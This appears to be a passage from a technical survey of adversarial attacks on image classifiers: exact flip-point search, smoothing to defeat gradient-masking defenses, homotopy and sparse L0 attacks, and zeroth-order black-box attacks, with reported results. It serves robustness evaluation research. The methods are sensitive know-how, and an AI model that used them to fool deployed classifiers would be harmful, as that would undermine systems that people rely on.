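GeoCert always continues from the nearest face, so it cannot end at the wrong part of the boundary, as a single path can. Even if the search is interrupted, the distance to the nearest face in the queue is a lower bound on the distance to the flip point. Pixel bounds only make the regions smaller. But GeoCert has to open every region that is closer to the input than the flip point, unless a bound on the steepness of the scores rules it out.

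Jordan and colleagues tested it on networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7, and compared it with mixed-integer programming, which represents the state of each ReLU by a variable that is 0 or 1. These are the average times per image for L2 distances:

| Layer sizes | ReLUs | GeoCert | Mixed-integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-10-50-10-2 | 70 | 4.8 s | 4.0 s |
| 784-20-20-2 | 40 | 21.9 s | 5.8 s |
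| 784-20-20-20-2 | 60 | unfinished after 300 s | unfinished after 300 s |

The true distances were on average 31.6% smaller than those found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, a much larger gap than Croce and Hein found. The networks and attack settings may explain the difference. Exact search on networks of this size can show how far an attack is from the optimum, but it is infeasible for image networks of ordinary size. The first layer of ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, has 802,816 ReLUs, so a single region could have that many faces.

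### What a Newton step costs

An exact Newton step for the closest flip point uses the matrix J, which has one row and one column per input, plus one more of each for the multiplier. Stored as 64-bit numbers, J takes about 43 MB for the 2,304 inputs of the largest 2019 network and 76 MB for the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. For 150,528 inputs, J has 22.7 billion entries and takes about 181 GB. At that size, solving the equations directly would require on the order of 10¹⁵ operations per step, and computing the second derivatives one column at a time would take 150,528 additional passes through the network.

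Matrix-free methods avoid storing J by solving the equations iteratively, using only products of J with vectors. Automatic differentiation computes each product in a few times the time needed for a gradient, and a vector of 150,528 numbers takes 1.2 MB. The number of iterations depends on the curvature. A strongly smoothed network may need only a few, but the second derivative of softplus at the ReLU's kink is β/4, so the equations become harder to solve as β grows and the network approaches its original form. First-order correctors use only gradients, so each step takes less computation, but they may need many more steps.

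An unsmoothed ReLU network doesn't have this problem. Its second derivatives are zero within each region, so the Newton step reduces to a formula with one gradient. But this step alternates between two points in the wedge example.

The amount of computation also grows with the number of classes, because the 2019 method follows a separate path for each wrong class. A standard ImageNet network would require 999 paths. With 10 steps per path and 100 gradients per step, one image would take about a million gradients. Following paths only for the few classes that seem closest would reduce this number, but it might miss the closest flip point.

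### Smoothed gradients against gradient masking

Evaluators have also used smoothing on larger networks to test whether a model that looks robust is only masking its gradients. Athalye and colleagues tested thermometer encoding this way. This defense turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. The encoding is a step function, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. They replaced each step with a ramp when computing gradients, but used the real encoding when computing outputs. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.031 per pixel, an earlier attack designed for this defense had left accuracy at 50%, and their attack reduced it to 0%. When the defense also included adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, which is lower than for adversarial training alone.

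*Boosting Gradient for White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) changes the gradients of ordinary ReLU networks, on the grounds that the ReLU blocks some useful gradients and lets misleading ones through. The resulting directions are meant only for raising the loss, and reversing one does not give the corresponding direction for lowering it, so they are not the gradient of any function. They can guide an attack, but they don't define a smoothed network whose flip points a continuation method could follow.

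The k-winners-take-all defense is designed to mask gradients. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replace the ReLU with an activation that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. The outputs jump whenever the set of winners changes, and the jumps are so dense that the gradient at a point is of little use for predicting the outputs nearby. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) evaluates this defense because it takes gradient masking to an extreme. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the white-box attacks that exposed its weakness used PGD with 400 iterations and an averaging technique to improve the gradient estimate.

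A function of one variable shows why averaging helps. Let f(x) = x − 2⌊x⌋, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down. Its slope is 1 between whole numbers, but it drops by 2 at each whole number, so it falls by 1 per unit overall. After averaging over Gaussian noise with ρ = 0.5, the slope is between −1.03 and −0.97 everywhere, close to the overall trend. The attack has to average the values of f before estimating the slope. Averaging the slopes themselves would still give 1, because they leave out the jumps.

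Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, turned this into a general method that can be added to existing attacks. They smooth the loss with the Weierstrass transform (Gaussian averaging) and report that this strengthens both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks on defenses with rugged losses, whether or not those defenses use randomness.

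The attack on thermometer encoding takes its outputs from the real classifier at every step, so it can stop at the first input that changes the label. A continuation method has to wait until its surrogate has turned back into the original classifier. If the original masks its gradients, the gradients become useless again near the end of the path. By then, the point may be close enough to the boundary for bisection, which needs only labels, to finish the search. With k-winners-take-all, the two highest scores may jump past each other without ever being equal, but bisection can still locate the jump.

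## Lowering a sparsity penalty step by step

*Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (Zhu, Chen and Wang, 2021) keeps the trained network fixed and gradually lowers a penalty on the number of values that the perturbation changes. Because the attack works on the real network throughout, rather than on a surrogate, it can stop at the first perturbation that produces the wrong label.

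### Why counting is hard

The attack solves

minimize f(x₀ + δ) + λ‖δ‖₀ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x₀ + δ ≤ 1.

Here f is the attack loss, which is low when the network gives the wrong label. For targeted attacks, Zhu and colleagues use the cross-entropy for the target class, and for untargeted attacks they use Carlini and Wagner's logit-difference loss. The L0 count ‖δ‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in δ, and the weight λ sets the penalty for each one. Each entry corresponds to one color value, and a CIFAR-10 image has three for each of its 1,024 pixels, so δ has 3,072 entries.

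Once we know which entries to change, finding the best sizes for the changes is an ordinary continuous problem. But there are about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose five entries out of 3,072, and we can't use the gradient of the count of nonzero entries to find a better choice. The count stays constant until an entry becomes zero or stops being zero, and then it jumps by one, so its gradient is either zero or undefined.

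The count also creates a huge number of local minima. Suppose δ minimizes the loss among all perturbations that change only a certain set of entries. Changing one more entry, however slightly, adds λ to the objective, while a tiny change can lower the loss only by a tiny amount. So δ is a local minimum for every positive λ, and this includes δ = 0, the unchanged image. Exact continuation from δ = 0 would therefore never leave the original image. The attack leaves it only because its solver takes steps of finite length.

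### The thresholding step

Suppose the gradient of f has a Lipschitz constant M, meaning that it changes by at most M times the distance moved. Around the current perturbation δᵏ, the loss then has the upper bound

f(x₀ + δ) ≤ f(x₀ + δᵏ) + ∇f·(δ − δᵏ) + (M/2)‖δ − δᵏ‖².

A proximal gradient method minimizes this bound plus the penalty. Completing the square turns the problem into

minimize (M/2)‖δ − s‖² + λ‖δ‖₀, where s = δᵏ − ∇f/M.

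The vector s is the result of an ordinary gradient step. Both terms are sums over entries, so we can solve for each entry separately. Let pᵢ be the permitted value closest to sᵢ. There are two candidates:

- δᵢ = 0, which costs (M/2)sᵢ²
- δᵢ = pᵢ, which costs λ + (M/2)(pᵢ − sᵢ)²

The second is cheaper if

sᵢ² − (pᵢ − sᵢ)² > 2λ/M.

When sᵢ is a permitted value, this reduces to |sᵢ| > √(2λ/M). The step then keeps large entries unchanged and sets small ones to zero, which is called hard thresholding.

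For three gray pixels with ε = 0.05 and M = 2, the right side of the condition is λ. The first pixel has a brightness of 0.99, which can rise by only 0.01.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step s | 0.09 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Closest permitted value p | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| s² − (p − s)² | 0.0017 | 0.0025 | 0.0009 |
| Result at λ = 0.002 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Result at λ = 0.001 | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0 |

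Pixel 1 has the largest gradient step but enters only at the lower λ, because the brightness limit cuts off most of its change. When it enters, its change jumps from zero to 0.01.

### The algorithm

Zhu and colleagues put the thresholding step inside two loops. The inner loop solves the problem for one value of λ, and the outer loop lowers λ:

1. Choose the first λ. Starting from δ = 0, raise λ until one step of the solver leaves δ at zero, then lower it in finer steps until δ begins to change. Multiply the result by a constant.
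2. Run the solver from the previous perturbation for a fixed number of iterations. After each one, keep at most r + v entries, where r is the number of nonzero entries at the start of this round and v is a constant.
3. If the network now gives the wrong label, stop.
4. Otherwise, check whether the nonzero entries are much smaller than ε on average. If so, reduce v for the next round and run some gradient descent on the nonzero entries alone.
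5. Lower λ by a factor and return to step 2.

We can estimate where the search for the first λ ends. At δ = 0, an entry with gradient gᵢ has sᵢ = −gᵢ/M. If the limits do not interfere, the entry becomes nonzero when λ falls below gᵢ²/(2M), so the entry with the largest gradient in magnitude becomes nonzero first.

The solver is an accelerated proximal gradient method. It extrapolates from the last two perturbations before it takes the gradient and applies the threshold. Extrapolation can overshoot on a nonconvex loss, so the solver checks each result and corrects it if the objective hasn't fallen enough. M is unknown for a neural network, so the solver finds a suitable step length by line search.

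Step 4 deals with local minima. If many entries are nonzero but most are far below ε, the attack isn't making full use of them. The extra gradient descent puts almost all the weight on the loss and little on the size of the perturbation, which pushes these entries toward ε. Zhu and colleagues call this step a post-attack perturbation, although it happens before the attack has succeeded.

The method has no final clean-up step, so an entry that became nonzero early and is no longer needed stays in the perturbation unless the threshold happens to remove it. Such a step could reset the entries to zero one at a time and keep each reset that preserves the wrong label. This would take one network evaluation per entry.

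### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For targeted attacks, Zhu and colleagues used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images, each with nine target classes. For untargeted attacks, they used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 ImageNet images. The CIFAR-10 network had four convolutional and two fully connected layers, and its accuracy was 80%. The ImageNet network was Inception-v3. The limit ε was 0.05.

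They compared their attack with three others. GreedyFool picks entries with large gradients and then removes those it doesn't need. SAPF multiplies each change by a variable that is 0 or 1 and optimizes both, and StrAttack looks for perturbations concentrated in groups of pixels. All the attacks succeeded on every image. These are the averages for targeted attacks:

| | GreedyFool | SAPF | StrAttack | Homotopy |
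|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: entries changed | 289 | 518 | 546 | 165 |
| CIFAR-10: L2 size | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10: seconds | 0.43 | 100 | 143 | 22.6 |
| ImageNet: entries changed | 10,837 | 54,743 | 55,410 | 2,706 |
| ImageNet: L2 size | 3.18 | 0.98 | 1.14 | 2.13 |
| ImageNet: seconds | 71 | 1,590 | 2,243 | 517 |

The homotopy attack changed 5.4% of the entries on CIFAR-10 and 1% on ImageNet. In untargeted attacks, it changed 72 entries on CIFAR-10 and 387 on ImageNet, compared with 116 and 1,128 for GreedyFool. Its advantage was larger on a ResNet-18 with 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where it changed 248 entries in targeted attacks, compared with 668 for GreedyFool.

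GreedyFool is the fairest comparison because it enforces the same limit as the homotopy attack on how much each entry can change. SAPF and StrAttack have no such limit, and Zhu and colleagues tuned them until their largest changes averaged close to 0.05. This probably made both attacks change many more entries than they otherwise would have. Their perturbations on ImageNet are also less than 60% as large in L2 norm as the homotopy attack's. GreedyFool was about 53 times faster than the homotopy attack on CIFAR-10 and 7 times faster on ImageNet.

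Zhu and colleagues also tested a version that counts groups of neighboring pixels instead of single entries. The threshold then applies to the sum of sᵢ² − (pᵢ − sᵢ)² over each group. On average, the attack changed 5.5 of 80 groups on CIFAR-10 and 8.7 of 423 on ImageNet, again with a success rate of 100%.

### How much the homotopy contributes

An ablation separates the lowering of λ from the additional controls. The simplest version uses the same solver with a single λ, chosen by binary search. Another lowers λ step by step but has neither the cap on new entries nor the extra gradient descent. These are the average numbers of entries changed in targeted attacks:

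| | Binary search for λ | Lowering λ only | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 283 | 223 | 168 |
| ImageNet | 13,582 | 16,343 | 2,889 |

Compared with no homotopy, lowering λ without the controls reduced the count by 21% on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 20% on ImageNet. Adding the controls then reduced it by another 25% on CIFAR-10 and by more than 80% on ImageNet, so most of the gain on ImageNet comes from the controls.

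The cap on new entries may matter most. With at most v new entries per round, the perturbation can have at most m·v nonzero entries after m rounds, whatever the value of λ. An attack could keep this cap and drop the penalty, changing up to v more entries each round until it succeeds. The ablation does not include this variant, so we can't tell whether the full attack needs λ.

### The older homotopy for least squares

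Lowering a sparsity penalty works much more predictably in the problem that inspired the attack. Xiao and Zhang (2012), in *A Proximal-Gradient Homotopy Method for the Sparse Least-Squares Problem*, minimize

½‖Ax − b‖² + λ‖x‖₁,

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Their method also lowers λ in stages, with warm starts. Under assumptions that are common in sparse recovery, they prove that every iterate along the path is sparse. The number of iterations grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy, so each further correct digit takes about the same amount of computation.

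The simplest case shows what changes when we replace this penalty with a count. With one unknown and the data term ½(x − 1)², the two penalties give these minimizers:

| λ | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty λ·\|x\| | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Penalty λ for any x ≠ 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the absolute value as the penalty, the objective is convex and its minimizer moves continuously from 0 toward 1 as λ falls. If the penalty is the count instead, 0 and 1 are both local minima at every positive λ, and the global minimum jumps from 0 to 1 at λ = ½. After the jump, a warm start from 0 is no closer to the new solution than it was before λ fell.

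A neural network's loss is not convex either, so the remaining guarantees no longer hold. Zhu and colleagues found that the solver can start from a sparse perturbation and converge to one that isn't sparse, and that a small reduction in λ can suddenly add many entries. They introduced the cap for this reason. The theory behind their solver guarantees only that it converges to a critical point, and the unchanged image is already one. The theory also assumes that the loss has a Lipschitz gradient, but the gradient of a ReLU network such as Inception-v3 jumps at every kink.

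Using the absolute value for the attack would make the penalty convex, but it would favor a different kind of perturbation because it penalizes the size of each change. Two changes of 0.02 get a smaller penalty than one of 0.05. When the goal is to change few entries, each changed entry should go to the limit if that helps. On CIFAR-10, the average nonzero entry in the homotopy attack's perturbations was 0.048, compared with 0.014 for SAPF. SAPF's perturbations had three times as many nonzero entries but a slightly lower sum of absolute values.

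### Later tests of the homotopy attack

Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022), in *SAIF*, compared the homotopy attack with their own on ImageNet. SAIF optimizes a mask with at most k entries together with the sizes of the changes. It uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which at each step moves part of the way toward the corner of the permitted region that looks best according to the gradient. These are the targeted success rates on Inception-v3, where pixel values run from 0 to 255:

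| Largest change | Entries | Homotopy | SAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | 200 | 18% | 84% |
| 255 | 600 | 91% | 100% |
| 100 | 200 | 18% | 66% |
| 100 | 600 | 72% | 100% |
| 10 | 3,000 | 58% | 90% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 85% | 100% |

SAIF was clearly better, but some of the homotopy attack's results are hard to explain. With 100 entries, the homotopy attack's success rate rose from 0% to 9% when the largest permitted change fell from 255 to 100. A looser limit allows every perturbation that a tighter one does, so a well-tuned attack should not do worse with it. On ResNet-50, the homotopy attack failed on every image at every setting, even with 2,000 entries and no effective limit on their size. This looks more like a setup problem than a property of the attack, because the attack succeeded on every image in Zhu and colleagues' tests, including those on a smaller residual network.

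The group version also did badly in a later comparison. In *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues report that it succeeded on CIFAR-10 in 63% of untargeted attacks and 51% of attacks targeting the least likely class. Their own attack, ATOS, always succeeded and was more than 1,500 times faster. They considered the homotopy attack too slow to run on ImageNet. However, they describe it as a form of perturbation factorization, which is SAPF's method, so they may not have reproduced it accurately.

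ATOS is itself a continuation method, and it smooths the count. It replaces ‖δ‖₀ with

Σ (1 − exp(−δᵢ²/(2σ²))),

which is convex as long as no |δᵢ| exceeds σ. The attack starts with a σ large enough for this and, in most of the experiments, halves it from stage to stage, with warm starts. As σ shrinks, the sum approaches the true count. The path therefore leads from many small changes to a few large ones, whereas the 2021 attack starts with no changes and adds them.

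The pixel version of ATOS groups the three color values of each pixel. In untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-152, it changed an average of 98 pixels, compared with 393 for PGD₀, which projects ordinary PGD steps onto a fixed number of pixels. On a vision transformer, PGD₀ changed fewer pixels than ATOS, 170 compared with 211. Heshmati and colleagues do not test ATOS with a fixed σ, so it is again unclear how much the homotopy contributes.

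### A fixed approximation with a moving threshold

The smoothing in Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, does not change during the attack. They approximate the count by

Σ δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.1 counts as 0.91 of an entry and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The attack sums these counts, divides by the number of entries in the image, and adds the result to a loss that becomes zero once the predicted label is wrong. Gradient descent then alternates between making the example adversarial and making it sparser, so the attack doesn't need to search for a penalty weight, unlike Carlini and Wagner's attack.

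The approximation alone doesn't produce sparse perturbations, and in an ablation it slightly changed every entry of the image. After each step, σ-zero therefore also sets to zero every entry of the perturbation whose magnitude is below a threshold τ. This threshold starts at 0.3, rises slightly whenever the current example is adversarial and falls whenever it isn't. The 2021 attack uses the same kind of hard thresholding, with a threshold of √(2λ/M), but σ-zero can raise its threshold again after lowering it too far. σ-zero also keeps searching after its first success and returns the sparsest adversarial example it found.

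Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with other minimum-norm attacks, giving each 1,000 iterations. BBadv starts from an input that is already misclassified and follows the decision boundary toward the original image. FMN (Fast Minimum-Norm) is a faster gradient attack. The table gives the median number of entries changed, with the seconds per image in brackets:

| Model | σ-zero | BBadv | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
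| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks | 11 (0.7) | 16 (4.7) | 26 (0.6) |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 attacks | 32 (0.4) | 34 (5.3) | 52 (0.2) |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-18 | 5 (1.2) | 7 (232) | 12 (0.7) |
| ImageNet, trained against L∞ attacks | 23 (5.7) | 31 (178) | 58 (4.3) |

The main comparison does not include the homotopy attack. The counts in the two papers are also not comparable, because σ-zero can change an entry by any amount within the pixel range, while Zhu and colleagues allowed at most 0.05. An attack with that limit has to change more entries even if its search is equally good. Still, σ-zero handles ImageNet images in seconds without solving a sequence of subproblems. The homotopy attack takes several minutes, which is hard to justify unless the limit on each change is essential.

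σ-zero also did well against fixed-budget attacks, with the budget set as a number of entries. It had the highest success rate in 17 of 18 configurations, ahead of Sparse-PGD, which follows gradients, and Sparse-RS, which changes entries at random and keeps only improvements.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports a very different ranking. In runs of 10,000 iterations with a budget of 20 pixels, σ-zero failed on 19–37% of the test images on nine robust CIFAR-10 models, the better version of Sparse-PGD on 6–15%, and the paper's own attack, GRS, on 3–12%. The budget probably explains much of the difference, because it counts a change to all three color values of a pixel as one change, while σ-zero tries to minimize the number of separate values changed. The runs were also ten times as long, and σ-zero uses part of each run to reduce perturbations that already fit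 the budget.

GRS keeps the number of changed pixels fixed and repeatedly swaps some of them for others. The gradient determines which swaps it is likely to try, but it accepts a swap only if the true loss falls. When GRS accepted every swap, its failure rate on the images was 9 to 29 percentage points higher.

The measurements behind this rule are also relevant to the thresholding step, which selects new entries by their gradients. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between the gradient's prediction for a new pixel and the actual effect of changing it was only between 0.10 and 0.28. On ImageNet models, it was between −0.21 and 0.04. These figures are for changes across the full pixel range, and gradients should predict the effect of a change of 0.05 much better, so the problem is probably less severe for the homotopy attack as Zhu and colleagues used it. But when larger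 changes are allowed, an entry added first because of its large gradient may contribute little to changing the label.

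## Gaussian smoothing and black-box attacks from 2022

The sparse attacks smooth a count or lower a penalty and leave the network's scores unchanged. Since 2022, researchers have also applied Gaussian smoothing to the whole attack objective, including the network, and then shrunk the smoothing width ρ. These attacks estimate the Gaussian average from random samples using only the network's outputs, so they work in the black-box setting. However, they need tens of thousands of queries per image, and their gradient estimates are very noisy. For text inputs to language models, other researchers have tried a chain of easier models.

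### A gradient from function values

Let f be the attack objective, for example Carlini and Wagner's penalty plus the squared distance to the original image. Its smoothed version fᵨ(x) is an integral over all points y of f(y) times a Gaussian density centered at x. Only the density depends on x, and differentiating it with respect to x multiplies it by (y − x)/ρ². With y = x + ρu, this gives

∇fᵨ(x) = E[f(x + ρu)·u]/ρ = E[(f(x + ρu) − f(x))·u]/ρ.

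The two forms are equal because u averages to zero. Neither contains a derivative of f. *Universally Empowering Zeroth-Order Optimization via Adaptive Layer-wise Sampling* (2026) notes that fᵨ is differentiable even where f is not. An attack draws K random vectors u, evaluates f at each x + ρu and averages the results.

The noise in this average depends mostly on the number of inputs d. If f is linear with gradient a, each sample contributes (a·u)u. This equals a on average, but the expected squared error of the mean of K samples is

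(d + 1)‖a‖²/K.

With 10 samples and the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, the error in the gradient estimate is typically 17.5 times as long as the true gradient, and the estimate points about 87 degrees away from the true gradient. With the 150,528 inputs of an ImageNet image, the error is 123 times as long and the angle is 89.5 degrees. Getting the angle down to 45 degrees takes about one sample per input, as many queries as measuring the slope in each input separately.

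For a linear f, the width ρ makes no difference, but real objectives are curved. At the minimum of f = ½L‖x‖², the true gradient is zero, yet a single-sample estimate has a typical length of about ½Lρd^1.5. Curvature therefore adds noise when ρ is large. Errors in the function values add noise when ρ is small. For example, if the classifier rounds its outputs, the estimator divides the rounding error by ρ. Leaving f(x) out of the second formula has a similar effect, because it adds f(x)²d/(Kρ²) to the squared error.

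### Updating the point and the width together

The method of Hazan and colleagues is a double loop, with a full minimization before each reduction of the width. The inner loop needs a rule for when to stop, and it spends many queries on an exact solution of a problem that is about to change. Iwakiri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Single Loop Gaussian Homotopy Method for Non-convex Optimization*, take one step in x and then lower ρ immediately:

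x ← x − β·ĝ
ρ ← γρ

Here ĝ is the sampled gradient, β is the step size and γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.999, the width halves every 693 steps.

A second version treats ρ as another variable to minimize over. This makes sense because an average can't be lower than the lowest value of f, so the joint minimum of fᵨ(x) over x and ρ is at ρ = 0. The method estimates the sum of second derivatives Δfᵨ by averaging

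(‖v‖² − d)(f(x + ρv) − f(x))/ρ²

over Gaussian vectors v. It lowers ρ by a multiple of this estimate, or to γρ if that is lower. The heat equation has an extra factor of ρ, but leaving it out only changes how fast ρ falls. The extra queries roughly double the computing time per step.

The convergence proof assumes that f has a minimum, a bounded slope and a Lipschitz gradient. Using only function values, the method takes on the order of d²/ε² steps to find a point where ‖∇f‖ is at most ε. If ρ falls fast enough, this drops to d/ε², the same rate as ordinary descent with sampled gradients. With exact gradients of fᵨ, the corresponding rates are d^1.5/ε² and 1/ε².

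The faster rate with function values requires ρ to shrink by a factor of about √d in an initial stage, and the guarantee covers only the steps after that stage. The theorem shows that a homotopy need not slow the descent, but it guarantees only a stationary point, so it does not show that the homotopy leads to a better solution. A ReLU network also violates the theorem's assumption of a Lipschitz gradient.

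### The first image attacks

Iwakiri and colleagues attacked 100 CIFAR-10 and 100 MNIST images, accepting any wrong label. They used networks from Carlini and Wagner's public code. Each attack took 10 samples per step and ran for up to 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and 20,000 on MNIST, so a full run needed at least 100,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 200,000 on MNIST. Two of the baselines, ZO-SGD and ZO-AdaMM, keep ρ fixed, and ZO-AdaMM also adapts its step sizes. The distortion is apparently the squared L2 size of the change, averaged over successful attacks.

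| | CIFAR-10: success | Steps to first success | Distortion | MNIST: success | Steps to first success | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-SGD | 88% | 835 | 0.076 | 67% | 1,171 | 4.83 |
| ZO-AdaMM | 85% | 3,335 | 0.050 | 71% | 261 | 4.25 |
| Double loop | 65% | 6,789 | 0.249 | 84% | 6,166 | 5.16 |
| Single loop, fixed γ | 93% | 4,979 | 0.246 | 96% | 1,537 | 4.32 |
| Single loop, derivative rule | 92% | 4,436 | 0.150 | 96% | 1,342 | 4.37 |

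The single loop clearly beats the double loop. It also clearly beats the fixed-width methods on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 its lead over them is only 4 to 8 images out of 100. According to Iwakiri and colleagues, the fixed-width methods fail when they get stuck at the unchanged image. All the attacks gave the loss a weight of 10. Carlini and Wagner had searched for a suitable weight for each image, and a similar search here might have turned some of the failures into successes.

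The homotopy's larger distortions on CIFAR-10 are a serious weakness for a minimum-norm attack. Its successes on harder images, which need larger changes, probably don't fully explain the gap, because it also appears on individual images that every method solved. One picture of a cat needed a distortion of 0.0016 with ZO-AdaMM, 0.0045 with ZO-SGD and about 0.075 with either single-loop version.

The schedule may explain part of the large distortion on CIFAR-10. The attack first succeeded there after an average of 4,979 steps, when ρ, with γ = 0.999, was below 1% of its starting value. The smoothing had typically almost disappeared by then, and the attack had already moved the image a long way. On MNIST, ρ was still at about 21% of its starting value at the average first success, and the distortions were similar to those of the other methods.

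### A pocket that smoothing hides

Smoothing can also lead an attack to the wrong part of the boundary. Let the input be x₀ = 0 on a line, and let the other class occupy the interval from 0.9 to 1.1 and everything beyond 3. The smallest change that alters the label is 0.9. Let g be 1 where the label stays the same and −1 where it changes. Then

gᵨ(x) = 1 − 2p,

where p is the probability that x + ρu lands in the other class. The smoothed boundary is where p = ½.

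At ρ = 1, the pocket is too narrow to produce a boundary. Even at its center, p is only 0.10. The only smoothed flip point is at 2.97, and the path leads from there to 3:

| ρ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip point on the path | 2.97 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3 |
| Closest flip point of the pocket | none | none | none | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

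The pocket reappears when ρ falls below 0.148, but by then the path is near 3 and does not reach it, so the attack returns a change more than three times as large as necessary.

Starting with a narrower width doesn't solve the problem, because any width large enough for the attack to detect the pocket from x₀ also erases it. At ρ = 0.148, the largest width that preserves the pocket, the slope of gᵨ at x₀ is about 5 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 0.1 at ρ = 1.

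Individual queries contain more information than their average. At x₀ = 0 and ρ = 1, 4.8% of the samples land in the pocket, so a step with 10 samples has a 39% chance of hitting it. An attack that keeps every misclassified sample would soon find it. This becomes harder with more input dimensions. Suppose the pocket is a slab between 0.9 and 1.1 in one of 3,072 directions. The same 4.8% of samples land in it, but noise in the other directions puts them about 55 away from the image, and the attacker has to remove that noise afterward. If the pocket is small in every direction, practically no sample hits it.

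Iwakiri and colleagues constructed a similar case, a function with a deep hole around (10, 0) that smoothing with ρ = 5 removes. Starting from (15, 0) at that width, the version with a fixed γ passed over the hole and ended near x = 0 or x = −3, where the function is about zero. The derivative rule lowered ρ quickly near the hole and found the minimum of −56.7. But this rule would not help with the pocket. At x = 1 and ρ = 1, gᵨ falls as ρ rises because the wider noise reaches more of the region beyond 3, so the rule would not lower ρ faster.

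Smoothing can also steer a search to the wrong place without erasing any narrow features. The Himmelblau function has four equally low minima, but at ρ = 2 its smoothed version has a minimum close to the original function's local maximum. The double loop started there and reached none of the four minima, although plain gradient descent found one.

### Giving the best points more weight

Instead of shrinking ρ, Xu (2024), in *Global Optimization with A Power-Transformed Objective and Gaussian Smoothing*, changes the function before smoothing it. With f now standing for a quantity to maximize, such as the negative attack loss, the method maximizes

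E[exp(N·f(x + ρu))]

at a fixed width. A large N gives the highest values of f most of the weight, so a narrow peak can outweigh a broad but lower one.

This can recover the pocket. Each misclassified point gets the weight e^(−N|x|), and every other point gets zero. With N = 0, the average is p, which keeps rising beyond 3. With N = 1 and ρ = 1, the average has a single maximum, at about 1.07. An ascent from 0 stops there, inside the pocket, and bisection back toward 0 then finds the boundary at 0.9.

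Xu proves that this works in general if f is continuous and has a single global maximum. For any ρ and any distance δ, when N is large enough, every stationary point of the smoothed function within a bounded region lies within δ of that maximum in each coordinate, so ρ doesn't need a schedule.

But the required N can be enormous for images. Suppose the region around the maximum extends a tenth of ρ to either side in each coordinate. A sample lands in it with probability 0.08 in one dimension, but 10⁻³³⁷⁵ in 3,072 dimensions. To make up for this, N times the gap in f between this region and its surroundings would have to be about 7,800, and the attack would still never draw a sample there. Xu used N = 0.02 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10. With values this small, the method is probably much closer to ordinary Gaussian smoothing than to the case the theorem covers.

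The stated convergence rate has changed as well. The 2024 version leaves a factor of 1/ρ² out of the gradient and concludes that a small ρ speeds up convergence. The follow-up, *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (Xu, 2025), includes the factor and concludes that a small ρ slows convergence. The number of steps is close to the order of d⁴/(ρ⁴ε²), where ε is the bound on the squared gradient norm. In the same terms, the single-loop method has a faster rate of d/ε, but it reaches only a stationary point of f.

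For the first experiments, Xu trained an MNIST and a CIFAR-10 network with defensive distillation at T = 100 and attacked 100 images on each for 1,500 steps, always targeting the least likely class. The transformed objective and both single-loop versions succeeded on every image, while the double loop succeeded on 86% of the MNIST images and 69% of the CIFAR-10 images. Xu measured similarity by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared size of the change to the image's squared variation around its mean. On MNIST, the transformed objective averaged an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.54 and 0.36 for the single-loop versions, so its changes were roughly 40% smaller than those of the better single-loop version. On CIFAR-10, the derivative rule did slightly better, with 0.99 compared with 0.98.

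### A shrinking width on ImageNet

The 2025 follow-up keeps the exponential weighting but reintroduces the homotopy. Xu argues that a large smoothing width ρ gives a usable gradient far from the maximum but shifts the maximum of the smoothed function, while a small ρ does the reverse. The new method therefore shrinks the width over time, setting it to ρ₀βᵗ + b at step t, with β = 0.999 in the main image attacks.

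The largest test was a targeted attack on a pretrained ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet images and again taking the least likely class as the target. Pixel values ranged from −1 to 1. With 10 samples per step and at most 3,000 steps, each attack was limited to about 30,000 queries.

| | Success | L2 size | Steps to the smallest successful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weighting, shrinking ρ | 78% | 35.8 | 1,389 |
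| Exponential weighting, fixed ρ | 47% | 36.5 | 1,780 |
| Single loop, derivative rule | 67% | 28.1 | 2,330 |
| Single loop, fixed γ | 43% | 92.8 | 2,167 |
| ZO-AdaMM | 61% | 104.9 | 2,896 |
| ZO-SGD | 80% | 180 | 3,000 |
| Double loop | 0% | – | – |

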